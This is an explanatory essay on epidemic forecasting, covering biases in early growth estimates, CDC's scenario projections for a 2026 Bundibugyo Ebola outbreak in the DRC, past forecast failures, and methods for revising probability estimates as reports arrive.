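An estimate of how many people are infected now is only a starting point for predicting how many will be infected later. The projection depends mostly on the growth rate. Suppose an outbreak has 500 cases today and keeps growing exponentially:

| Doubling time | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,320 | 4,000 | 256,000 |
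| 14 days | 1,000 | 2,210 | 43,100 |
| 21 days | 790 | 1,350 | 9,750 |

The highest projection is 1.7 times the lowest after two weeks and 26 times the lowest after 90 days. An error of δ in the daily growth rate multiplies the projection by e^(δt) after t days, so its effect grows over time. An error in the starting count changes every projection by the same factor. If the outbreak really has 1,000 cases today, every figure in the table doubles.

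Even a fairly precise growth rate therefore gives a poor long projection. A 14-day doubling time means growth of about 5% a day. If the standard error is one percentage point, the 95% interval after 90 days runs from 7,400 to 251,000 cases. Forecasters knew the growth rate much less precisely than that in late May 2026. Scientific American reported that McCabe and colleagues were comparing doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days. The team used these to estimate the outbreak's current size, where the choice matters less. In a 90-day projection, a 7-day doubling time would have given 86 times as many cases as a 14-day one.

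### Why early growth looks too fast

Expanded testing made the Ebola outbreak's early growth look faster than it was. Confirmed cases were doubling about every five days in early June, but the detailed case records and virus genomes suggested that infections were doubling every 10 to 12 days. Extending the five-day doubling from the 515 cases on 6 June would have given 22 million cases by 22 August, about five times the population of Ituri.

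Growth estimates would tend to be too high even with perfect testing, because nobody studies the outbreaks that die out. *Estimating the basic reproductive number during the early stages* (Rebuli, Bean and Ross, 2018) points out that officials usually detect an outbreak only once it has become established. By then it has survived the period when chance could have ended it, usually because it happened to spread quickly at first.

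The size of this bias can be worked out in a simple model. Suppose each patient is infectious for 10 days on average and infects R = 1.5 others. Starting from one patient, two-thirds of such outbreaks die out by chance. Averaged over all outbreaks, the number of infectious people grows as e^(rt), with r at 5% a day. Averaged over only the outbreaks that are still going, it is

(R × e^(rt) − 1) / (R − 1)

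After 30 days, the average is 4.5 people across all outbreaks and 11.4 across those that haven't faded out. An analyst who fits exponential growth from one patient to 11.4 will get a doubling time of 8.5 days instead of 13.9, and a reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) of 1.8 instead of 1.5. The bias shrinks with time, and fitting only days 30 to 60 gives a doubling time of 12.8 days. *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks* (2023) therefore recommends either starting the fit later or using a model that excludes outbreaks that fade out.

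In *Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak*, Mercer, Glass and Becker (2011) add two other causes of overestimation. Analysts may mistake imported cases for local spread, and outbreaks often begin in groups where transmission is unusually high. Japan's first wave of H1N1 influenza in May 2009 was mostly among schoolchildren, and its growth implied a reproduction number of 2.0 to 2.6. In *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number from early epidemic growth*, Nishiura, Chowell and colleagues (2010) repeated the estimate with later data and a model that separated age groups, and got 1.21 to 1.35.

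Missed early cases can have the same effect. Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti examine this possibility in *Refining reproduction number estimates to account for unobserved generations of infection*. If four known patients seem to have infected 12 people, the reproduction number looks like 3. But if four more patients were never found, the 12 infections came from eight people, and the reproduction number was really 1.5.

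### When early estimates are too low

Contact tracing can push the reproduction number the other way. Analysts often calculate it from the growth rate and the generation time, which is the time from one person's infection to the infection of someone they infect. If g(s) is the share of generation times that last s days, then

R = 1 / ∫ e^(−rs) g(s) ds

For a given growth rate, a shorter generation time means a lower R, because the epidemic grows less between one generation of patients and the next. Contact tracers usually start with a new patient and look for the person who infected them. In a growing epidemic, most of the people who could have infected that patient caught the disease recently, so tracers find too many short generation times.

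*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) calculates the effect of this and related errors using values from the West African Ebola epidemic. The estimated reproduction number could be up to 20% too low. But an analyst who had the correct reproduction number and used the faulty generation times to calculate growth could get a growth rate up to 62% too high. With a true doubling time of 18 days, an error of that size would make a 90-day projection more than eight times too large.

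Chance can also make an outbreak look milder than it is. *Correlation of viral loads in disease transmission could affect early estimates* considers a disease in which people infected by someone with a low viral load tend to have a low viral load themselves, so the first chains of infection may spread slowly. In one simulated outbreak, the estimated reproduction number was 1.96 on day 26, 3.68 on day 38 and 4.02 on day 50. The misleading estimates could also look quite precise.

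Overestimates seem to be the more common problem, but it is better to check which of these causes is present than to mark down every early estimate. In the DRC in June, the obvious cause was testing, and the genetic estimate of growth was useful because it did not depend on the number of tests.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome allowing for everything that might happen, including changes in the response, whereas a scenario projection gives the probability if the response takes a particular form. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su et al., 2026) notes that even forecasts are conditional, since they extend past trends under a model's assumptions. But a forecaster has to judge how likely those assumptions are to hold, which a scenario projection doesn't require.

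Scenarios can be turned into a forecast by weighting them:

P(outcome) = Σ P(scenario) × P(outcome in that scenario)

In June 2026, CDC published projections for the Ebola outbreak under four levels of patient isolation. It gave a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August if 20% of patients were isolated, and a 17% chance if 50% were. It did not say how likely each level was, but according to Newsday, a CDC official told reporters that actual isolation was probably at the lower end of the range. Someone who took that to mean an 80% chance of 20% isolation and a 20% chance of 50% isolation would have forecast a 55% chance of at least 20,000 cases.

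Public statements can easily blur this distinction. In CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), a speaker described the 65% as two out of three "scenarios", when it was the share of simulations within a single scenario. *Ebola could top 10,000 cases by late August without stronger response* (Omollo, 2026) reported the same projections on 10 July and kept the condition in its headline. By then, however, the projections' starting point was almost seven weeks old. For confirmed cases to rise from the 1,759 in that article to 10,000 by 22 August, they would have had to double every 17 days, but they were doubling about every 25.

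### The CDC projections of June 2026

CDC's model, described in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, is a branching process. Each simulation starts with one person infected by an animal. The computer randomly draws how many people that patient infects and when, then does the same for each new patient. The number of infections each patient causes varies widely, so a few patients can cause much of the spread.

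Officials had confirmed only a few of the reported deaths, so the modellers did not know how many people had died by 24 May. They tried totals of 50, 100 and 200. For each total, they ran simulations until 500 had reached it by that date, with a first death no later than 24 April. They then continued those 500 outbreaks for 90 days with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients entering isolation. They assumed that isolation began an average of two days after symptoms and that isolated patients infected no one else.

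The results below are the main ones the modellers published:

| Deaths assumed by 24 May | Patients isolated | At least 10,000 cases | At least 20,000 cases | At least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 85% | 65% | 69% |
| 50 | 50% | – | 17% | 22% |
| 50 | 70% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 20% | – | 76% | 87% |
| 100 | 70% | – | – | 10% |
| 200 | 70% | 42% | – | – |

#### The assumed reproduction number

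The median reproduction number in the simulations calibrated to 50 deaths was 2.51. ECDC warned that the projections might be too high, because the estimate from an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak was only 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02).

The calibration could not settle the matter, because a single death total can fit either a fast outbreak that began late or a slow one that began early. The modellers had started with a median of about 2.5, based on published estimates for Ebola, and noted that the calibrated values were nearly identical to that assumption. The 2.51 therefore came almost entirely from the starting assumption.

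*Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* lists generation times that average about 15 days. With these generation times, cases double about every 11 days if the reproduction number (R) is 2.51, and about every 32 days if it is 1.37. R also determines the share of patients who must be isolated to stop the outbreak from growing. If isolation were immediate, that share would be 1 − 1/R, which is 60% for an R of 2.51 and 27% for 1.37.

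The evidence on early growth favours CDC's figure, though ECDC's objection was reasonable. A doubling time of 11 days is close to the 10 to 12 days estimated from case records and genomes, while 32 days is well outside that range. The weaker assumption was that people would keep behaving the same way for three months.

#### What had happened by 22 August

On the target date, the DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 confirmed deaths, according to ESCMID. Whether these figures support the model depends on what counts as a case.

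The evidence on isolation depends on which cases are counted. Confirmed cases totaled fewer than 10,000. With 50 deaths assumed, the model gave a total below 10,000 a 15% chance at 20% isolation and a 94% chance at 70%, so the confirmed count suggests that isolation worked well. But the model simulated everyone who was infected, whether or not a laboratory tested them. Africa CDC's August statements about missed cases imply a true total of roughly 10,000 to 17,000. The model gave a total between 10,000 and 20,000 a 20% chance at the lowest level of isolation and a 5% chance at 70%, so the estimated true total is evidence of poor isolation.

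The second reading fits what is known about the response. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) has no August figures on how many patients were isolated promptly, but it reports that 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment units. Since 48% of confirmed patients had died, at least 28% died outside a unit, and at most 72% can have been isolated in one until they died or recovered. If officials were finding 30% to 40% of all cases, at most 22% to 29% of infected people were isolated in this way, and many of them probably arrived more than two days after falling ill.

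So the 20% scenario was the closest to reality. Its most likely result was at least 20,000 cases, which probably did not happen, but this is a mild failure because the model gave a 35% chance of fewer. Growth was also slower than the model implied. Isolating 20% of patients would reduce the reproduction number from 2.51 to about 2.0, but the estimated true totals for late May and late August suggest it was 1.3 to 1.6.

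People may have become more careful, a change the modellers had acknowledged leaving out. *The Final Size of a Serious Epidemic* argues that fear of a dangerous disease can change behaviour before official measures begin, making the epidemic much smaller than a simple model predicts. It also notes that people may respond more strongly to a projection that assumes they won't respond.

### A slowdown that did not continue

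Analysts made the opposite error later in the summer. One team used official counts up to 14 July, when the DRC had 2,073 confirmed cases, to project the total six months ahead. They fitted two curves that flatten over time and also tried assuming a constant number of new cases per day.

| Assumption | Projected confirmed cases, 14 January 2027 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment (logistic curve) | 2,624 | 2,446–2,980 |
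| Continued deceleration (Gompertz curve) | 3,942 | 3,519–4,668 |
| 47.6 new cases a day | 10,839 | – |

The analysis appeared online on 18 August. Two days later, the confirmed count was 5,105, already above the January figures from both curves. By 17 November it was 11,613, according to WHO, and had passed even the highest projection two months early.

The Gompertz curve has the form

C(t) = K × exp(−b × e^(−ct))

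where K is the final size, and b and c set when and how fast the curve flattens. An analyst who fits it to a slowing outbreak has assumed that the slowing will continue until the outbreak ends. Here K was 3,954. The published interval around the projection measured how far the data scattered around the curve and allowed nothing for the possibility that the curve was wrong.

The slowdown in the data was also partly an artefact. Wider testing had inflated growth in confirmed cases in late May and early June, and as that effect wore off, this growth fell faster than growth in infections. The testing surge could therefore lead a forecaster first to expect explosive growth and then to conclude wrongly that the outbreak was ending.

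When the team refitted the Gompertz curve to data from four earlier dates, it predicted too few cases for 14 July each time, by 27% from the earliest date and 6% from the latest. A Bayesian version gave a six-month interval of 1,948 to 2,839, which began below the number of cases already confirmed. The analysts said that their projections might be too low and called them planning scenarios. Given those test results, they would have done better to drop the flattening curves or make their intervals much wider.

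In September, the Congolese health minister said the outbreak was under control, but WHO and Africa CDC disputed this, according to IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026). Reported cases may have peaked. They averaged about 80 a day between 26 August and 7 September, when WHO's total reached 6,757, and about 67 a day from October to December. But even if the peak had passed by 7 September, 46% of the cases confirmed by 2 December were still to come.

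A simple projection from December would extend the recent pace of 67 confirmed cases a day, taking the total past West Africa's 28,610 around the end of July 2027. Africa CDC's comparison, reported by Xinhua, sounds more alarming because the outbreak had 1.5 times as many cases at week 28 as West Africa's had at the same stage. Multiplying West Africa's final total by 1.5 would give about 43,000, but only if the two epidemics had the same shape. There is little reason to think they do, because West Africa was reporting far more cases a week at that point.

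### The 2014 projection of 1.4 million cases

In its best-known epidemic projection, from September 2014, CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases.

The calculation used data up to late August. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 in Sierra Leone, and the modellers assumed this would continue for almost five months without further intervention or changes in behaviour. They multiplied the result by 2.5 because they thought officials were recording only two cases in five.

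By the target date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. Multiplying by the same 2.5 gives 47,000, so the projection was about 30 times too high.

Defenders of the 1.4 million projection usually say it was a warning. Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, said when it was published that he did not expect it to come true, and the modellers later argued that it had helped to mobilise aid. The same report included a second scenario in which 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise effectively isolated by late December, and the epidemic was nearly over by 20 January. The actual epidemic was much closer to this scenario than to the one with 1.4 million cases.

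This is a fair defence against the charge that CDC made a bad forecast, but it is weaker support for the claim that the projection saved hundreds of thousands of people. Liberia's cases peaked at about the time the projection appeared, before most of the promised treatment units had opened, so changes already under way in burials, care and everyday contact must have caused much of the decline. A modeller looking at past Ebola outbreaks could have expected some change of this kind. CDC could have informed the public better by saying how unlikely the scenario without changes was.

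### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Forecasting competitions show how far ahead models have been useful. The RAPIDD Ebola challenge, held after the West African epidemic, asked teams to predict four outbreaks at five points in time. The outbreaks were simulated, so the organisers knew the true outcomes and could control the amount of noise in the data. In 2018, Cécile Viboud and colleagues compared eight models and found that forecasts of weekly cases became less accurate as the horizon grew from one week to four, and that the average of all the models did better than any single one.

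Complicated models were no more accurate than simple ones. Models with few parameters, fitted only to recent data, forecast weekly cases best. Estimates of the final size were within 20% of the truth by the second time point, just before the peak. But every team did badly on the fourth outbreak, which had noisy data and no effective control and was the most like the DRC in 2026.

Many teams later submitted weekly predictions of real COVID-19 data to forecast hubs. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of deaths in the United States and found that errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. About a third of the models did no better than a baseline that carried recent numbers forward. In Europe, Katharine Sherratt and colleagues (2023) found that the combined forecast of cases became less accurate between one and four weeks ahead, while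 the combined forecast of deaths stayed about as accurate.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already ill, so forecasters can partly count them. Next month's new cases will include people who catch the disease from someone who is not yet infected. Generations of Ebola infection are about 15 days apart, so a four-week forecast covers roughly two generations and a 90-day projection covers six.

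These averages also hide the worst failures, which tend to come when an epidemic changes direction. Memon and colleagues point out that reporting delays harm forecasts most near these turning points, because the data still show the old trend.

### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

It is unclear how much officials should rely on long projections when they are this unreliable, and two epidemiologists disagreed about it in March 2020. John Ioannidis of Stanford wrote on 17 March that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. Using data from the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship, he estimated that anywhere from 0.05% to 1% of infected Americans could die. He calculated that about 10,000 people would die if the rate was 0.3% and 1% of the population caught the virus.

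Marc Lipsitch of Harvard replied the next day that enough was known to act. The virus had overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy, and nothing suggested that it would stop spreading on its own after infecting 1% of the population. Social distancing would also allow time to collect the data Ioannidis wanted.

The United States passed 10,000 deaths within three weeks. Ioannidis had offered that number as an illustration and also mentioned a pessimistic case with tens of millions of deaths worldwide. His assumed death ratio of 0.3% was not far from later estimates of about 0.5%. His big error was in the number of infections. By February 2022, nearly 200 million Americans had been infected, 60 times the 3.3 million in his example. He had asked for better data on the death ratio when the more important uncertainty was how far the virus would spread.

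Lipsitch had the better argument about timing. If infections double every five days, there will be about seven times as many after a two-week wait for a survey, so the survey would have to be very informative to justify the delay.

Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner continued the argument in a forecasting journal. They wrote that COVID-19 forecasting had failed, and blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, high sensitivity to small changes, and groupthink. Some of their evidence was strong. Cripps, Tanner and others had found that up to 70% of actual next-day deaths by state fell outside the 95% intervals forecast by a prominent American model. Because those forecasts looked only one day ahead, the misses cannot be explained by errors compounding over time. The three wanted modellers to publish full probability distributions, test them continually, and consider the harm done by lockdowns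 as well as by the virus.

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that a single-number forecast of a heavy-tailed quantity is useless even if it turns out right, so the failure of such forecasts is no reason to relax. They argued that officials should act on the possible extremes, without waiting for a reliable forecast, when an epidemic might grow very large and early action would do little harm compared with the worst outcome.

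Both sides rejected point forecasts but disagreed about what to do without them. Taleb and his colleagues are persuasive about the first weeks, because uncertainty about the growth rate makes very large outcomes more likely, and delay makes them harder to prevent. Their rule is less helpful later. A hospital can't use it to estimate how many beds it will need in two weeks, and a government can't use it to decide when to lift a restriction. The hubs show that models can provide some guidance over those periods. Ioannidis and his colleagues were also right that restrictions can do serious harm, and this harm matters more the longer the restrictions last.

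## Revising the estimate as reports accumulate

A projection starts to go out of date when the next situation report appears, and the forecaster has to decide how much to revise the estimate. That depends mostly on whether the report is new information or repeats something already counted, whether the forecaster expected it, how probable it would be under each of the competing hypotheses, and whether the people who collect the data have changed their methods.

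### Four reports on one outbreak

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether infections in a district are growing or steady. All the numbers in this example are invented. Infections were growing at this stage in one-fifth of past outbreaks, so the starting odds of growth are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

First, a health centre reports three patients with no link to any known case. The chance of such a report in a given week is 40% if infections are growing and 10% if they are steady. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds of growth from 1:4 to even.

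The next day, a news agency reports three unexplained cases in the district. A phone call shows that they are the same three patients. The agency would have run the story whether or not infections were growing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 50%.

Suppose weekly confirmed cases rise from 5 to 15 while the laboratory increases its testing from 50 to 150 tests a week. If infections are steady, 10% of tests should still be positive, giving 15 expected cases. If infections are growing, assume the positive share rises by a third, giving 20 expected cases. Under a Poisson distribution, a count of exactly 15 has a 10% probability if infections are steady and a 5% probability if they are growing, so the tripled count is mild evidence against growth.

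The last piece of evidence is that a neighbouring town with a working laboratory has reported no cases for two weeks. The chance of a case appearing there by now was 50% if infections were growing and 20% if they were steady, so the chance of seeing none was 50% with growth and 80% without it.

| Report | Chance if growing | Chance if steady | Likelihood ratio | Odds on growth | Probability of growth |
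|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Three unlinked patients | 40% | 10% | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| News story about them | Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 cases after tests tripled | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Two weeks of silence nearby | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 24% |

A forecaster who mistook the news story for evidence of a second cluster would have put the probability of growth at 80%. If the forecaster then compared 15 cases with 5 and ignored the number of tests, the third report would have looked like 14-to-1 evidence for growth, raising the forecast to 98%.

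The laboratory's expansion was publicly known, so the forecaster could have predicted a rise to about 15 before it happened. Writing down the expected figure before each report arrives is a simple way to notice this. Without such a note, a forecaster can easily react to the whole change, even though only the unexpected part is new information.

### Reports that share a source

Most dependence between reports is only partial, and harder to spot than a repeated news story. Suppose k reports are equally reliable, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is

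σ² × [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

The average of n independent reports would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Collecting more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here.

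| Correlation | 5 reports are worth | 20 reports are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In odds form, the forecaster can raise the likelihood ratio of one report to the power of the effective number. If five reports agree and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, they multiply the odds by 243 if they are independent, but only by 3.7 if their correlation is 0.8. (This is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and all the reports give the same value, and a reasonable approximation otherwise.)

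Forecasters rarely have the data to measure c, so they must estimate it by tracing where each report came from. Around the start of June 2026, Dawn and Geo News both reported that suspected Ebola cases in the DRC had fallen to 116. Both attributed the figure to WHO, so the second article did not confirm the first. Shared methods cause the same problem. The 20 negative results in Bunia all came from an assay made for the wrong species, and another 200 from the same assay would have added almost no information.

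### Time without an event

Many forecasts concern whether something will happen before a deadline, such as a neighbouring country reporting its first case within 90 days. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, discusses the simplest version, in which the event is equally likely to happen at any time. If the initial forecast for T days is P, then after t days without the event it should be

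1 − (1 − P)^((T − t)/T)

A 30% forecast of an event within 90 days falls to 21% after 30 days without one and 11% after 60, just because less time is left. If the forecaster was unsure of the rate, the quiet days are also evidence that it is low, so the forecast should fall faster. With the gamma-Poisson method and a shape of ½, it would be 19% after 30 days and 9% after 60.

An infected person is not equally likely to fall ill on every day after exposure. Ebola's incubation period is 2 to 21 days, so being healthy the day after exposure is no evidence that a contact has escaped infection. Suppose a contact has a 20% chance of being infected, and that half of infected contacts fall ill by day 8 and 95% by day 16 (invented figures). A contact still healthy on day 8 has an 11% chance of being infected, and one still healthy on day 16 has a chance of about 1%.

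A lack of reports is stronger evidence against an event when the event was more likely to have been reported. If d is the probability that an event would have been reported by now, and false reports are negligible, a lack of reports multiplies the odds of the event by 1 − d. Surveillance teams could not reach several health zones in the DRC in early October 2026, so a lack of reports from a zone did not always mean there was no spread. For a zone with a 30% chance of hidden spread, a lack of reports lowers that chance to 4% if teams had a 90% probability of finding the spread, but only to 28% if they had a 10% probability.

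A missing report can be a sign of trouble. If a clinic misses 5% of its daily reports in normal times and 20% when it is overwhelmed, a missing report quadruples the odds that it is overwhelmed.

### Why revisions should not be predictable

A coherent forecast equals its own expected future value. If a forecaster says 30% today but expects to say 40% on average next week, today's forecast should already be 40%. In the earlier virus test example, the patient had a 20% chance of infection before the test. The test had a 19% chance of raising that to 96% and an 81% chance of lowering it to 2.5%, and the probability-weighted average of those two results is 20%.

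The direction of a revision can still be predictable. In that example, the test will usually lower the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, had treated slow, predictable updating as a mark of poor reasoning. Lewis replies that coherence fixes only the average of future forecasts, so their distribution can still be lopsided. In the 90-day example, the forecaster can be 99.6% sure that tomorrow's forecast will be about 0.3 points lower. There is also a 0.4% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, which makes the expected change zero.

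Lewis is right, as outbreak forecasts illustrate. If an Ebola outbreak with 300 cases has a 21% chance of passing 3,000, the forecast will end at zero in about four outbreaks out of five. A forecaster who follows many such outbreaks will mostly revise downwards, but one who starts at zero to avoid those revisions will miss the large outbreaks.

The official count for a recent week nearly always rises as late reports arrive. Because this rise is expected, an estimate for that week should already allow for the late reports, as a nowcast does, and so should not rise on average as they come in.

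In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the crude death ratio rose from 17% in June to almost 50% in December. A forecaster who had used it as the risk of death would have had to revise the estimate upwards repeatedly, although much of the rise came from deaths that were foreseeable from the start.

Watching one forecast drift is a poor way to tell whether a forecaster updates too slowly. Lewis recommends checking many resolved questions to see whether, for example, events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. If a forecaster's early forecasts are well calibrated but the later ones are increasingly underconfident, the updates were probably too small.

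### A check on one's own revisions

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test that compares how much a forecaster's estimates moved with how much uncertainty there was to remove. The test uses only the record of forecasts, so nobody has to judge what each report meant.

Let p be the first forecast, and add up the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. Because the expected change at each step is zero, the expected square of the next change is the expected square of the next forecast minus the square of the present one. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the last forecast and the first:

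expected total squared movement = E(final forecast²) − p²

The final forecast is 0 or 1, and each of those equals its own square. The expected square is therefore just the probability of ending at 1, which is p. So

expected total squared movement = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a squared movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The average of the two cases is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

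A forecaster can apply the test by adding up the squared changes over many resolved questions and dividing by the sum of the initial p(1 − p) values. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or neglects the base rate, and one well below 1 suggests that they underreact or stick too closely to their first forecast. The careless forecaster in the worked example went from 20% to 50%, 80% and 98%. If infections then proved steady, the squared changes would total 1.18, compared with an expected 0.16.

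One question is seldom enough to prove that a forecaster is irrational. A perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 50% could still have a total movement well above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin could prove only that such a forecaster's total exceeds about 2 less than 5% of the time, though their simulations suggest the real cutoff is nearer 1.3. A single forecast that barely moved can never be proof of irrationality. For their ordinary statistical test, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 12 questions that start at 50% or 33 that start at 10%.

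When new data revise an estimate of a quantity, the expected squared change in the estimate equals the expected reduction in variance. For the hantavirus cluster on the MV Hondius, the weak prior carried as much weight as data from six patients. It implied that data from 13 patients would typically move the estimated death ratio by about 15 percentage points. The estimate fell by seven points, from 33% to 26%, and a change of that size is no reason for concern.

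### Too little and too much

Psychologists first concluded that people update too little. In the classic experiments, participants see chips or cards drawn from one of two known mixtures and judge which mixture they came from. In his 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards found that people changed their opinions in an orderly way and in the right direction, but needed two to five observations to change them as much as one observation should have. He called this conservatism. In three such experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), people were less conservative when each observation was less informative.

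Other experiments found that people jump to conclusions from tiny samples. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarised work with Dale Griffin that explains both errors. People respond mainly to how extreme the evidence looks (its strength) and too little to how reliable it is (its weight). Weight includes sample size and, for a glowing letter of recommendation, the writer's credibility.

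Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on the favoured side 70% of the time. Most people find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60. But the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which is three in the first case and four in the second. The probability that the coin favours heads is therefore 93% after the five tosses and 97% after the 60. Edwards had mostly used large samples with unremarkable proportions, where neglecting sample size makes people too cautious.

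Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a task closer to an emergency, in that the situation itself could change. Forty participants at the University of Chicago watched balls drawn from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. Participants saw 18 sequences of ten draws and, after each draw, gave the probability that the switch had happened. The experimenters told them the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the make-up of the urns (60%, 75% or 90% in the main colour), and paid them for accuracy.

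Participants paid too little attention to both the chance of a switch and the strength of each signal. In Massey and Wu's fitted model, they behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. They treated a ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2, and one with a ratio of 9 as if it were about 5.5. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People see change too readily when the situation is stable and the signals are noisy, and too slowly when the situation is unstable and the signals are clear. Practice reduced the bias only a little.

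*Demand Forecasting Behavior*, an experiment with time-series data, found the same pattern. It also found that these errors do more harm in stable settings, where forecasters react to noise, than in unstable ones.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, examined the effect of signal strength more closely. They gave 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths about a question with even starting odds. People reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, and too weakly to those that were right more than two-thirds of the time. The crossover was at 64%. They treated the very weakest signals as about twice as informative as they were. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, the average perceived value was

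0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, a signal that is right 90% of the time leaves people only about 83% sure. Participants who could buy signals also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

This helps explain why earlier researchers found so much conservatism. Augenblick and colleagues note that a survey of 21 papers with comparable experiments included none with signals that were right less than 60% of the time. They found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options, where real money was at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and each day's news was weak, and too little when the outcome was near. That evidence is less direct, because nobody knows how informative each day's news was.

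The early weeks of an outbreak produce the same mixture of weak and strong evidence, although none of these participants was forecasting an emergency. News stories, rumours and single-hospital anecdotes arrive daily, and each should change the estimate only slightly. Occasionally a result arrives that should change it a great deal, such as the Kinshasa laboratory's first positive samples in May 2026. The experiments suggest that people will give the weak evidence too much weight and the strong evidence too little.

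### Do small updates make forecasters accurate?

The largest study of updating outside the laboratory, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), analysed 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions in a US government forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. It measured each person's updating on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on one question could not affect both measures. The accuracy scores below run from 0 (perfect) to 2.

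| | Updated rarely | Updated often |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.394 | 0.292 |
| Large updates | 0.432 | 0.374 |

Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should make smaller updates. When they recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Updates 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction.

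Frequent updating may improve accuracy, since it was unrelated to the quality of people's first forecasts but was the best predictor of the quality of their last ones. However, frequent updaters also read more news and knew more about politics, which may explain some of their accuracy. The benefit also seems to shrink as people update more. The average person made only two forecasts per question, and among the tournament's top performers, who made about five, frequency was less strongly linked to accuracy.

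The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. Training improved accuracy by 8% to 10% and made updates 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the improvement (interval 9% to 55%) and more frequent updates for 17% (interval −2% to 35%).

The experiment shows that training works, but it is weaker evidence about the updates themselves because people were not randomly assigned to make small updates. A lesson on base rates could improve the first forecast, which would make large updates unnecessary. This alone could explain the estimated 29%.

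Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand forecasters from the same project and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than there should have been. This is compatible with the finding that slightly larger updates would have helped, because forecasters can move back and forth too much and still finish less certain than the evidence warrants. According to Augenblick and Rabin, people who neglect the base rate do both, because they forget part of what they learned earlier.

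Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, summarises the advice of Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, as making many small updates and an occasional big one. Tetlock also claimed that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicted success about three times as well as intelligence, but Kokotajlo could not find data for this or a definition of how that commitment was measured. The advice to make occasional big updates matters more in an emergency than in geopolitics, where most questions develop gradually. For example, a laboratory result can reasonably move a forecast from 5% to 90% in a day.

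### When to rebuild the model

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the forecaster has listed. Suppose one model predicted 100 cases last week, another predicted 150, and officials reported 400. The rule will shift almost all the probability to the second model, although both were badly wrong. The forecaster therefore also needs to check whether the best model's predictions are close to the reported counts.

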